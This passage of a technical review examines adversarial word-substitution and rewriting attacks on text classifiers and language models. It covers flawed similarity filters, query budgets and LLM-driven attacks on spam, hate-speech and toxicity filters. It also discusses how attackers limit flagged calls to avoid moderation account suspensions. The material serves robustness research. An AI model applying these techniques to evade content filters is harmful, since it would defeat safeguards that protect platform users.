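With two possible labels, 55.4 per cent is close to guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-ATTACK take their substitutes from a language model that predicts which words fit a gap. "Good" and "bad" both fit the gap in "a ___ film", so a fluent substitute can easily reverse the sentiment.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether the number of changed words mattered. Texts with more changes raised more suspicion and preserved less of the meaning, but participants were no worse at labelling their sentiment. The perturbation rate therefore partly predicts how noticeable an attack is, but not whether the original label still applies. The study did not test embedding distance in the same way.

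The study's sampling may make some attacks look worse than they are in practice. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40 per cent, whereas an attack may usually change far fewer. FGA and IGA were capped at 20 per cent, which favours them in the comparison.

TextFooler's results show that a text can keep its label and lose much of its meaning. Readers labelled the sentiment of its altered texts almost as well as they did the originals, but suspected that three in five had been altered. The labelling result fits Jin and colleagues' original evaluation, in which readers gave 92 per cent of 100 perturbed film reviews the same label as the original.

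Word substitutions are more likely to change the correct label in tasks that depend on finer distinctions. On QQP, where the task is to identify duplicate questions, *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people labelled only 71.5 per cent of TextFooler's texts correctly. One substitution changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". Such a change would probably not affect the label of a film review, but it can affect whether two questions are duplicates.

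### Why similarity filters accept bad substitutes

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced many of these errors to the lists of substitutes. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS ignores the senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something, so "commend" would fit. WordNet also lists "urge" under another sense of "recommend", and PWWS may substitute that instead.

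Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made in news items. Only 20.2 per cent matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4 per cent came from a different sense. Lists built from word vectors had a similar problem. A word's 30 nearest neighbours included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in another sense. WordNet is a strict standard, since a word can suit a sentence without being a listed synonym, but the gap is too large for this strictness to explain fully.

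A similarity filter is supposed to remove bad candidates. To test this, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item, using one kind of substitute at a time, and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler does. Similarity fell at almost the same rate for synonyms and antonyms. Even with random common words, average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. The distributions for different kinds of substitute overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid substitutes from invalid ones.

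Raising the threshold can also favour the wrong candidates. The texts with the highest similarity differed from the original only in the form of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". These changes keep the meaning but usually break the grammar. Chiang and Lee found many of them in the output of the stricter version of TextFooler, even though that version used a grammar checker.

They therefore tested the checker, LanguageTool. They took 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. So the stricter attack's "zero grammatical errors" means only that this checker found none, and some of the texts counted in the attack's 10.6 per cent success rate on MR may still be ungrammatical.

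### Newer encoders and language models as judges

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that these faults persist in some newer systems. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes "negation blindness" in general-purpose encoders and proposes an added component to reduce it. Frias found large differences between encoders, so a newer one may help. But when Frias switched the audited software to the encoder that had done best in the controlled tests, its accuracy on separately written texts was 43 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

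Another fix combined embedding similarity with word overlap. It reached 75 per cent accuracy on the first set of texts but only 53 per cent on the separately written ones. The relation between wording and meaning differed between authors, so a threshold that suited one collection failed on the other. An attacker's threshold could fail in the same way if it were set on substitutions and then applied to a language model's rewrites.

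Language models can also compare two texts directly, without reducing each to a vector. Frias tried a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It scored a faithful rewrite above a broken one 83 per cent of the time on one collection, but only 53 per cent on the separately written collection.

*SPARTA* (2025) is an attack that paraphrases queries to models that locate objects in images. It used language models to judge which rewrites were true paraphrases, but they accepted too many false ones, so it added a similarity filter based on Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B encoder. The best threshold on human-annotated examples was 0.825, at which 67 per cent of the accepted texts were true paraphrases. About a third of the attack's apparent successes could therefore be invalid, even before it selects for texts that cause errors. The combined accuracy score implies that the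 filter kept about 85 per cent of the true paraphrases.

These tests do not cover the strongest language models of 2026, which may be better at comparing meaning. An attacker who uses one still has to check its results against human judgements on the kind of text the attack produces, because a model that works on ordinary paraphrases may fail on odd ones.

### Whether failures lie farther from the original

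Another objection accepts that the distance is meaningful but holds that attackers should not minimise it, because models fail more often on distant texts. The main evidence comes from *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), which used 100 user queries, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and human annotators verified. Llama-2-13b-chat answered every version, and another model scored the answers. The worst paraphrase for each query was the one whose answer scored lowest.

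Fu and Barez represented each query by the vector that Llama 2 computes for its last token at the 20th of the model's 40 layers, and measured the straight-line distance between vectors instead of cosine distance. On average, the worst paraphrase was farther from the original query than two paraphrases of the same query were from each other. Across queries, the distance to the worst paraphrase had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree exactly.

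The first comparison is unfair because GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble the original, regardless of the quality of the answers. A fairer test would compare the original's distance to the worst paraphrase with its distances to the other nine.

The correlation shows that queries whose worst paraphrase is more distant tend to have a larger drop, but not that a more distant paraphrase of the same query is usually worse. Long or ambiguous queries might produce both greater distances and less stable answers. The vectors also came from the model under test, so they partly reflect how differently that model processed the query and its paraphrase. An independent encoder might give a weaker relation.

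Fu and Barez then used the idea to train models. They perturbed a model's internal vectors as far as they could while it still predicted the correct answer almost as well, and trained it to answer well despite the change. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to the worst paraphrase over GPT-4's answer to the original. For Llama 3, this rate rose from 1.44 to 1.99 per cent, compared with 1.77 per cent for training on ordinary extra paraphrases. For Mistral, the rate was 1.59 per cent with the new method and 1.64 per cent with the extra paraphrases. These small gains don't show that distance itself causes the failures.

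*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, also found a mixed pattern. The correlation between embedding distance and a changed answer was about 0.09 in magnitude for individual paraphrases, but 0.89 across types of paraphrase. Paraphrases that used a negation had the largest average distance and changed the answer 39.4 per cent of the time. Averages over types can hide most of the variation between individual texts, so the strong correlation does little to predict which paraphrase of a given question will change the answer.

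None of this evidence comes from perturbations made to deceive a model. GPT-4 wrote Fu and Barez's paraphrases to preserve the meaning, not to make Llama 2 fail, and nobody searched for failures close to the original text. Attack experiments are more relevant. In the human evaluation for *Elephant in the Room* (2020), texts generally became less readable as attacks became more successful. TextFooler was an exception, since readers found its texts at one setting slightly more fluent than the originals.

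When the number of attempts is fixed, a tighter limit on distance makes an attack less likely to succeed, because it leaves fewer texts to try. A longer search can offset this. Suppose 20 per cent of faithful paraphrases at distance 0.20 make the target model err, but only 2 per cent at 0.05. A single rewrite is then ten times as likely to succeed at the greater distance. But a minimal-distance attack needs only one close success, and if an attacker tests 100 texts at 0.05 with independent results, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent.

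Fu and Barez's result is harder to reconcile with using distance as a measure of quality. Human annotators had verified all their paraphrases, including the distant ones. If distance measured only lost meaning, all the paraphrases should have been close to their originals.

### What a flawed distance can still do

Despite these faults, embedding distance can still be used to exclude gross changes. Chiang and Lee tested how well word vectors separate correct synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The vectors scored 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words. They were designed to keep antonyms apart, which explains why they did better than the sentence encoder. For synonyms in the wrong sense, they scored only 0.63.

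An attacker can use word vectors to remove the worst substitutes before comparing whole texts. The closest attack also did slightly better in Liu and colleagues' human test, which gives some support to embedding distance as a measure of attack quality.

A stricter threshold is the simplest fix, and it raised human ratings of TextFooler's texts, but it is much less suitable for free paraphrases. With the encoder in Frias's audit, a threshold of 0.98 would have rejected the faithful rewrite, which scored 0.869, and accepted the broken one, which scored 0.9997. Frias also found that the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56, so a single threshold can't suit both. *PSF-Med* adds that stricter thresholds would remove more of the cases where models fail, so a test that uses them may overstate robustness.

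Better training of encoders addresses the cause more directly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tests encoders on statements rewritten to negate the original, hedge it or say that no evidence exists. A good encoder should place the hedged version closest to the original and the negated version farthest away. Such an encoder would help with rewrites that add "might" or "reportedly", though an attacker would still have to decide how much hedging is acceptable.

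Human checks are the most direct fix, but they are too expensive to use at every step of a search. The Mechanical Turk study paid six cents per rating and collected ten ratings per text, or 60 cents per text. At that rate, checking every candidate in a search of 1,000 would cost $600 for one original review. An attacker can afford to check the final text, but if people reject it, the calls made during the search are wasted.

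Human judgements are also noisy. In the Mechanical Turk study, on average only about five out of ten judges chose the most common rating for a text. The wording of the question matters too, because people, like the encoder, tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. Judges should therefore be asked whether the changes preserve the meaning.

### Searching for the measure's mistakes

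An imperfect measure becomes less reliable when an attacker optimises it. Suppose an encoder places a faithful text closer to the original than an invalid one nine times in ten, and a search compares one faithful success with 20 invalid texts that also change the label. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one invalid text is closer than the faithful one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Whenever this happens, the search returns an invalid text, and extra candidates make it more likely.

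The ungrammatical verbs in the stricter version of TextFooler are an example. The search found them because they scored well on similarity and passed the grammar checker, although nobody designed the attack to change verb endings. The attack therefore partly tested the checker instead of the classifier.

Replacing the distance limit with a language model doesn't prevent an attack from changing the text's meaning. Roa and colleagues used a language model to propose words to add to a review, and kept the word that most increased the classifier's error. Without an instruction to preserve the meaning, the additions were often nonsense or repeated words of the opposite sentiment, such as "perfect" several times in a row. Adding praise to a negative review can change what the review says, so some of the classifier's new labels may have been correct.

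A zero-shot perturbation avoids this pressure, because the rewriter doesn't produce many drafts and keep the one that scores best. Its mistakes are still more common among successful texts than among all its rewrites. Suppose 10 per cent of rewrites reverse the sentiment, and the target model gives a new label to 90 per cent of these but to only 10 per cent of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 rewrites, 90 reversed and 90 faithful ones would change the label, so half the apparent successes would be false.

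Human writers make similar mistakes. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in film reviews under strict instructions to keep the texts valid. Independent readers found that only 58 per cent of the edited reviews that changed the classifier's label had kept their original sentiment.

Better instructions are unlikely to give a zero-shot attacker control over distance. Fu and Barez note that prompting a language model gives little control over how far its paraphrase lies from the original, which is why they perturbed internal vectors instead. Anyone using a successful rewrite as evidence about the target model therefore has to check separately that it keeps the original meaning. With only one rewrite per original text, it is at least feasible for people to check every success.

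## How much quality each further model call buys

Even when a smaller distance means a better text, an attacker has to decide how many model calls to use to reduce it. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the improvement from each further call can shrink.

Suppose a rewriter writes independent versions of a review, and each version makes the target model err with probability 0.3. The successful versions lie evenly between distances 0.05 and 0.35. On average, m points scattered at random over an interval divide it into m + 1 equal parts, so the expected smallest distance among m successes is

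0.05 + 0.30/(m + 1)

Each success takes 1/0.3 calls on average, or about 3.3.

| Successes | Average calls | Expected smallest distance | Gain per extra call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 | – |
| 3 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 29 | 97 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

Increasing the number of model calls from 3 to 10 brings the adversarial text 0.075 closer to the original, but increasing it from 30 to 97 brings the text only 0.02 closer. The distance never falls below 0.05, no matter how many calls the attack makes.

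The attacker can get closer with the same number of model calls by measuring each rewrite's distance from the original before submitting it. After the first success, they can discard any rewrite that is farther away than their closest success without calling the model. If the failed rewrites lie over the same range as the successful ones, each submission still succeeds with probability 0.3, and each success halves the remaining gap above 0.05 on average. The expected distance is then 0.20 after 3 calls, 0.125 after 7, 0.088 after 10 and 0.069 after 13. This saves only calls to the target model, because the rewriter still has to write as many drafts as before. The estimate is also optimistic, because closer rewrites probably fail more often.

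Guided search fits this model even less well, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next text. A search like HQA-Attack's starts with many unnecessary changes, and undoing them can bring large gains early. But the search may then reach a text that no single change improves, after which further calls don't help. Independent rewrites don't get stuck like this, since each new one has the same chance of landing close to the original.

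### LBA under three call budgets

Guo and colleagues designed LBA, which uses only labels, to find close texts with few calls. The attacker starts from random synonyms, as in HQA-Attack, and restores some of the original words. They then repeat these steps until the call budget runs out:

1. They pick one of the positions where the starting text differs from the original and put a random synonym there.
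2. They score the new text by multiplying its quality by a measure of how often changes at that position have appeared in successful texts so far.
3. They compare this score with the current text's. The better the new text does, the more likely they are to submit it. If they reject it, they save a model call.
4. If the submitted text gets the wrong label, they restore any original words they can and keep the best text found so far.

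Half of the quality measure depends on reducing the share of words changed and a quarter on similarity to the original. Grammar and fluency make up the rest. The procedure adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. If c is the current text, x′ the new one, π the score and g the probability of moving from one text to another, the acceptance rate is

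min(1, π(x′) g(c | x′) / (π(c) g(x′ | c)))

If both moves are equally likely and the new text scores three quarters as high as the current one, the acceptance rate is 0.75, so in the standard version of the method the attacker would accept the new text three times in four. Accepting some worse texts lets the search escape dead ends.

Unlike a greedy search, LBA can also return to a position it has already changed, but a poor start still limits the result.

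Guo and colleagues set three call budgets for each collection, based on the average number of calls TextFooler needs. The table gives the average similarity of successful texts to their originals, with BERT as the target model:

| Texts | Calls allowed | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50, 100, 150 | 0.761, 0.854, 0.874 | 0.848, 0.869, 0.874 |
| AG | 100, 200, 300 | 0.718, 0.833, 0.865 | 0.850, 0.852, 0.865 |
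| Yelp | 200, 400, 600 | 0.794, 0.870, 0.900 | 0.926, 0.935, 0.942 |
| IMDB | 400, 700, 1,000 | 0.864, 0.899, 0.929 | 0.973, 0.975, 0.977 |

LBA reaches most of its quality at the smallest budget. On MR's short reviews, its lead over HQA-Attack is 0.086 at 50 model calls and disappears by 150. On the longer Yelp and IMDB reviews, it still leads at the largest budget.

HQA-Attack's gains from extra calls shrink sharply on MR against WordLSTM but only slightly on IMDB against BERT. On MR, similarity was 0.809 at 50 calls, 0.886 at 100 and 0.892 at 150, so the first 50 extra calls added 0.077 and the next 50 only 0.007. On IMDB, two steps of 300 calls added 0.034 and 0.030.

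The invented example implies that distance falls towards a floor, with the gap above the floor roughly inversely proportional to the number of calls. A curve of this shape, fitted to HQA-Attack's similarities at the first two budgets in the table, predicts the third to within 0.02 on all four collections. It slightly overestimates the improvement on the two collections of short texts and slightly underestimates it on the two collections of long ones. A long review probably starts with more unnecessary changes, so the search takes longer to run out of them. This is only weak support for the curve's exact shape, because each fit is tested against a single figure.

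LBA's lead at the largest budgets is less certain than it looks in the table. On IMDB with BERT and 1,000 calls, LBA changed 3.7 per cent of the words. HQA-Attack changed 10.1 per cent in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but only 3.6 per cent in Liu and colleagues' own. The two teams may have used different reviews and different versions of BERT, and Guo and colleagues counted the calls spent on finding the starting text. The evidence for LBA is therefore strongest at small budgets.

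One part of LBA's score, the information about positions, makes more of the submitted texts succeed, and the other part keeps them closer to their originals. When Guo and colleagues removed the position information, 22 per cent of the submitted texts on MR made BERT err. With only that information, 31 per cent did, but the texts were farther from their originals. The full method reached 29 per cent, and its texts were the closest to their originals. Guo and colleagues describe this as a test with 100 calls, although the full method's figures match those for 50.

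Texts with a smaller measured distance from the original didn't always keep its meaning. In one restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks". Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of texts made at the middle budget from 50 reviews in each of two collections, MR and IMDB. For MR's short reviews, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time on LBA's texts and 65.2 per cent on HQA-Attack's. On IMDB, the figures were 90.6 and 88.3 per cent.

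The same number of calls also achieved less against a stronger target model. With 50 calls on MR, attacks succeeded on 90.7 per cent of reviews against BERT and 71.7 per cent against a version of GPT-4o. LBA's average similarity was 0.848 against BERT and 0.786 against GPT-4o.

For the hard-label attacks in these experiments, extra calls mainly brought successful texts closer to the originals, because the attacks all used the same random start and succeeded on most reviews. For TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, extra calls instead raised the success rate on MR from 14 to 52 and then 73 per cent as the budget grew from 50 to 150 calls, while average similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.851. The later successes were probably on reviews that needed heavier changes, which can lower the average even when no individual text gets worse.

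### Earlier comparisons of search methods

New attacks often change both the search method and the set of valid texts, which makes it hard to tell what produced an improvement. Yoo and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by comparing search methods over the same sets. The table shows some of their results for Yelp reviews and BERT, with synonyms from word vectors and no limit on calls:

| Search method | Success rate | Average calls |
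|---|---|---|
| Rank words by deletion, then replace them in order | 33.7% | 189 |
| Greedy search over all words at each step | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search, keeping the eight best texts | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Greedy search used about 107 extra model calls for each percentage point of success it gained over word ranking. Beam search used about 1,480 extra calls for each point it gained over greedy search. Particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of texts and moves each one towards the best found so far, used 3,300 extra calls for each point it gained over beam search.

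Across their tests, Yoo and colleagues found that particle swarm used 6.3 times as many model calls as beam search and raised the success rate by 1.2 per cent on average. The ratio excludes one extreme case; including it would raise the ratio to 10.8. On MR, both methods reached a success rate of 21.8 per cent, but particle swarm used 2,413 calls and beam search used 175.

Text length and the number of substitutes affect which method uses calls best. The number of calls needed to rank words grows in proportion to the text's length. Greedy search tests the substitutes for every remaining word at each step, so the number of calls it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Ranking therefore did well on long reviews and under small budgets, and the slower methods overtook it as the budget grew. On SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, ranking often wasted calls because there were few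 substitutes to choose from.

A year later, *Don't Search for a Search Method* questioned how much these comparisons revealed about search. Its random method picks a position and a nearby word, keeps the change if it moves the target model's score towards an error, and repeats until the label changes. Under the same strict limits on MR, this method succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time with 15 calls, compared with 20.6 per cent with 35 calls for greedy search and 21.8 per cent with 175 calls for beam search.

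The curve is flat mostly because of the limits on substitutes. Each substitute needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the average word had only 0.72 neighbours that close. With so few options, a random choice was often as good as a careful one. The paper concludes that the benchmarks were too easy and their constraints too strict for useful research on search.

When it removed the limits, nearly every method succeeded on nearly every MR review. This makes it easier to see what extra calls do for closeness:

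| Search method | Success rate | Average calls | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitutes, with repeated passes | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Rank words by deletion, then replace them in order | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy search over all words at each step | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam search, keeping the eight best texts | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |

The first 132 extra calls cut the share of changed words by 21 percentage points, the next 964 by 7 points, and the last 1,393 by 0.3 points. These results support diminishing returns better than the success rates do, but they measure closeness only by the number of words changed. Many of the texts may also be invalid, because there was no limit on how much their meaning could change.

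Both comparisons attacked models from 2018 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date. Random sampling also does much worse on long texts. In tests on IMDB reviews by Lv, Wang and colleagues (*BufferSearch*, 2023), the random method used 125 calls per review and lowered BERT's accuracy only from 90.9 to 62.8 per cent. Their own attack lowered it to 11.7 per cent but used 502 calls per review.

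### Skipping calls with the help of earlier attacks

BufferSearch saves calls by reusing what the attacker learned from other texts. It ranks words as TextFooler does, but also keeps a table of how much each substitute lowered the target model's confidence in earlier attacks. Suppose replacing "delight" with "joy" in earlier positive reviews usually lowered the confidence much more than replacing it with "pleasure" did. When "delight" appears in another positive review, the attacker can test "joy" and skip "pleasure".

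The attacker ranks the substitutes by their average past effect and takes the one 30 per cent of the way down as a benchmark. They test only those whose effect was reliably larger than the benchmark's according to Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for differences in how much the results vary. If the table has no entry for a word, the attacker tests all of its synonyms, up to 50.

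Lv and colleagues compared the method with TextFooler on three target models and three collections of reviews. BufferSearch used 32.6 per cent fewer calls on average. The results for BERT show how little the extra calls had bought:

| Texts | Calls: TextFooler | Calls: BufferSearch | Accuracy left: TextFooler | Accuracy left: BufferSearch | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: BufferSearch |
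|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 145 | 86 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| Yelp | 502 | 347 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| IMDB | 694 | 502 | 11.2% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

On MR, TextFooler used 58 extra calls per review to lower BERT's accuracy by one more percentage point and reduce the share of words changed by 0.4 points. Many of those calls tested substitutes that were unlikely to be the best choice.

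A third attack, PWWS, used 285 calls per MR review against BERT and left the model's accuracy at 18.5 per cent, but it changed the fewest words of the three attacks, 13.6 per cent. More calls can therefore produce text closer to the original without making the attack succeed more often.

Lv and colleagues also capped the number of calls. At low caps, BufferSearch succeeded several times as often as the other methods, and the gap closed as the cap rose. The method suits someone who attacks the same model with many texts, since someone with a single text has no history to draw on and saves no calls. Increasing the history from 1,000 texts to 10,000 improved the results only slightly, so a very long history isn't necessary.

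### Static and Dynamic Deceptor

The attacks described so far change words one at a time. *From Insight to Exploit* introduced two attacks that prompt a language model to rewrite the whole text and then give it feedback for up to eight rounds. In the main experiments, the same language model was the target and also did all the other work.

Dynamic Deceptor divides the work between several instances of the model:

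1. One instance explains why the target model gave the original text its label.
2. A second uses this explanation to write instructions for changing the text.
3. A third follows the instructions and writes a new version.
4. The target model labels the new version, and another instance scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10.
5. If the label is still correct or the similarity is too low, the attacker returns to the first step with the failed version and its score.

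Static Deceptor leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions. The writer gets a fixed instruction and, after each round, feedback on whether its text changed the label and was similar enough. Both versions submit one draft to the target model per round, so they have the same limit on calls to it.

They differ much more in price and computing time. On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost $0.070 per text and Static Deceptor $0.015. On Llama-3-70B, they used 0.117 and 0.025 GPU hours. Counting calls to the target model doesn't capture this difference, which probably comes mostly from the dynamic version using more instances in each round and keeping a longer record of earlier instructions.

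The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Texts | GPT-4o: dynamic | GPT-4o: static | Llama-3-70B: dynamic | Llama-3-70B: static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.51% | 25.25% | 63.54% | 73.96% |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 92.00% | 98.88% | 89.66% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.00% | 60.00% |
| Fake news | 65.48% | 63.10% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Second spam collection | 47.36% | 44.06% | 61.28% | 75.42% |

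On SMS spam, the extra $0.055 per text doubled GPT-4o's error rate, or about $0.21 per additional success. On the second spam collection, each additional success cost about $1.67. On toxic comments, the extra spending produced no additional successes. These figures are approximate because the study gives one average price for all the tasks.

Small differences in the table may also be noise. In the study's separate analysis at the same similarity threshold, Dynamic Deceptor's success rate on GPT-4o was 69 per cent for toxic comments and 59.5 per cent for fake news, both about six points below the main results. The two versions differ by less than that on hate speech, fake news and the second spam collection, but the 26-point gap on SMS spam is much harder to explain by chance.

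An attacker could try the static version first and use the dynamic one only on the texts where it fails. At average prices, this would cost about $0.03 per toxic comment instead of $0.07. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the remaining texts would be harder and take more rounds.

#### What the rounds add

Neither attack is zero-shot, because each can use up to eight rounds of feedback. The closest result to zero-shot is the success rate before any feedback, at the start of the study's curve of success against feedback rounds. The study describes this rate as "notable" and reports that the attack achieves much of its success in the early rounds, so later rounds seem to add fewer new successes.

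That curve covers only Dynamic Deceptor, and even its first draft isn't strictly zero-shot, because the attacker has already queried the target model for a label on the original text and has an explanation of that label. Static Deceptor's first draft would be a better test, since its writer works from a fixed instruction without an explanation.

The attack also stops as soon as a draft changes the label and passes the similarity threshold, so it doesn't use further rounds to bring a successful text closer to the original. For four of the five collections, the study measured the embedding similarity of Dynamic Deceptor's texts on GPT-4o. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.65, far below LBA's. The study gives this measure little weight because the encoder gave only 0.29 to a rewritten spam message that the study considered effective.

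The language model that replaced the encoder as the similarity checker also made mistakes. With Llama-3-70B, Static Deceptor did better than the dynamic version on both spam collections, but many of its texts were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Llama still gave these texts high similarity scores, so part of Static Deceptor's lead may come from texts that a stricter checker would reject. The study recommends using GPT-4o for this check.

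For Dynamic Deceptor on Llama, raising the score threshold from 6 to 7 lowered the success rate on SMS spam from 63.5 to 40.6 per cent. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, but the drop shows how much an attack's measured success rate depends on what it accepts as the same text.

The highest success rates have a similar problem. Many rewritten hate-speech and toxic texts were less aggressive than the originals, and in one published example the rewrite removed the insult from a tweet, so some of the new labels may be correct. More rounds may therefore produce more harmless texts rather than more classifier errors.

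### When calls are not the main cost

How long an attacker should keep searching depends on how much improvement makes another call worthwhile. In the invented example, an attacker who required each call to bring the text at least 0.001 closer to the original would stop after about nine successes, or 30 calls, while one who required 0.01 would stop after two successes, or about seven calls. This calculation assumes that every call uses the same resources, and it ignores everything the attacker does between calls.

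#### Running time and preparation

Attacks can rank differently when compared by running time. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) tested GAversary, a genetic algorithm that uses the target model's scores. GAversary keeps a population of possible sets of word changes and combines successful ones. To add a change, it picks a word at random, looks for substitutes whose vectors suit the surrounding words, and keeps the one that moves the target model furthest towards an error.

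The table compares GAversary with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T, on MR. Calls are averages per review, and times cover the same subset of reviews for each attack:

| Attack | WordCNN: accuracy left | WordCNN: calls | WordCNN: seconds | BERT: accuracy left | BERT: calls | BERT: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 27.6% | 59 | 666 | 36.5% | 63 | 1,484 |
| A2T | 44.3% | 16 | 117 | 59.8% | 18 | 400 |
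| GAversary | 5.8% | 92 | 66 | 19.5% | 133 | 1,547 |

Against WordCNN, GAversary made the most calls but finished first. BAE uses BERT to suggest substitutes, which probably takes longer than calling a small target model. When the target is BERT, each call takes longer and GAversary loses its advantage. Singh and colleagues summarise its extra running time as about 5 per cent, but that figure applies only to the comparison with BAE on BERT. GAversary took about four times as long as A2T on the same target.

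GAversary's extra model calls made its attacks more successful, but the resulting texts were further from the originals. In attacks on BERT, it changed 20.7 per cent of the words, compared with 13.7 per cent for BAE and 12.0 for A2T. The algorithm favours texts that bring the target model closer to an error, does not reward staying near the original, and stops at the first success. It also does not constrain similarity or part of speech. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a larger set of permitted texts, which is the problem Yoo and colleagues tried to avoid.

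Attackers trained in advance need few calls for each text, but the training also takes calls. If it takes 10,000 calls, that adds 100 per text when the attacker has 100 texts and one per text when they have 10,000. BufferSearch similarly spreads the calls from its early attacks over later texts, although those early attacks also produce usable texts.

#### Detection and calls of unequal cost

The risk of detection may matter more than money or time. Guo and colleagues warn that sending many similar texts increases this risk. That is a problem for minimal-distance attacks, because their submissions tend to become more alike as the search gets closer to the original text.

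Some calls are also riskier than others. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, studied this with attacks on image classifiers. Their example is a filter for sexual content on a social network. If the filter labels an uploaded image correctly, it flags the image, and repeated violations can lead to a suspended account. An upload that gets past the filter is much cheaper. If each flagged call costs c and each unflagged call costs 1, then

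total cost = c × (flagged calls) + (unflagged calls)

About half the calls in standard attacks of this kind are flagged. If a social network suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses the account after about 20 uploads, far below the limit of 2,400 posts a day on X.

Avoiding flagged calls can also be wasteful if it takes too many unflagged ones. According to Salmani and colleagues, one earlier "stealthy" attack made about a million unflagged calls for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged calls would use up ten accounts, while the unflagged ones, at 2,400 posts per account, would use up about 400.

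Salmani and colleagues' method balances the two. A standard search between a successful image and the original tests the midpoint, then repeats this in the half that contains the boundary between wrong and right labels. Their method instead tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way along the interval from the successful image. If c is 1, this is the midpoint. If c is 9, it is a tenth of the way along, so the test is less likely to trigger a flag but usually rules out less of the interval.

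They made a similar adjustment to the calls an attack uses to choose its direction. With c at 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, the two changes together reduced one attack's median distance from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. With c at 2, the same attack's distance on the first network fell from 2.24 to 2.13. Counting calls equally is therefore reasonable when their costs are similar, but it can waste much of the budget when they aren't. These are straight-line distances between images, so they can't be compared with embedding distances.

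Text has no continuous path between two versions, and Salmani and colleagues expect this to make their method hard to adapt to language models. But an attacker who wants to undo ten edits faces a similar choice. If every call had the same consequences for them, they might undo five edits at once and check whether the label stays wrong. If they could lose their account over a correct label, they would have more reason to undo one edit at a time, because undoing fewer edits is less likely to bring that label back.

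A zero-shot attacker risks at most one flagged call per text, but the flags add up. If 30 per cent of attempts succeed and the account is closed after ten violations, the attacker could submit about 14 texts before losing it, and about four would get through. An attacker running a search in which half the calls are flagged would lose the account after about 20 calls, possibly before finishing a single text.

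## What success at the first attempt shows about robustness

A zero-shot perturbation can prove that a classifier has a weakness, but not that it is robust. If the classifier mislabels a faithful rewrite of a film review, it has a weakness on that review, whatever later tests show. A correct label shows only that it handled one of millions of possible rewordings.

The share of texts on which single attempts succeed is therefore a lower bound on the share that an attacker could break. Let p(x) be the chance that one rewrite of x keeps its meaning and makes the target model err. Then

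average of p(x) ≤ share of texts with p(x) > 0 ≤ share of texts with an adversarial version

Each text adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, and nothing if the rewriter can never break it, which gives the left inequality. The right inequality allows for adversarial texts that this rewriter would never produce, such as misspellings when it only paraphrases. The bound is uncertain when estimated from a sample. Thirty successes in 100 texts are consistent with a true average of about 22 to 40 per cent, so a cautious auditor would claim only the lower figure.

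### Which successes count

The bound fails if some of the successes changed the meaning. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DecisionRobust* by attacking Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that picks options and gives scores instead of writing text, on tasks such as filtering spam and choosing software tools. For 69.7 per cent of the tasks that Jev had handled correctly, at least one attack produced an error. They gave the altered tasks to two other language models, which did not see the reference answer, and kept a success only if both models still gave that answer. This lowered the rate to 36.6 per cent. On a collection built around negation, it fell from 98.0 to 20.4 per cent.

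The check can also discard valid texts, because a faithful rewrite that fools Jev may fool one of the checkers too. This error only lowers the bound, so it still holds as a lower bound. Accepting a text whose meaning has changed is more serious, and two language models can both miss the same change.

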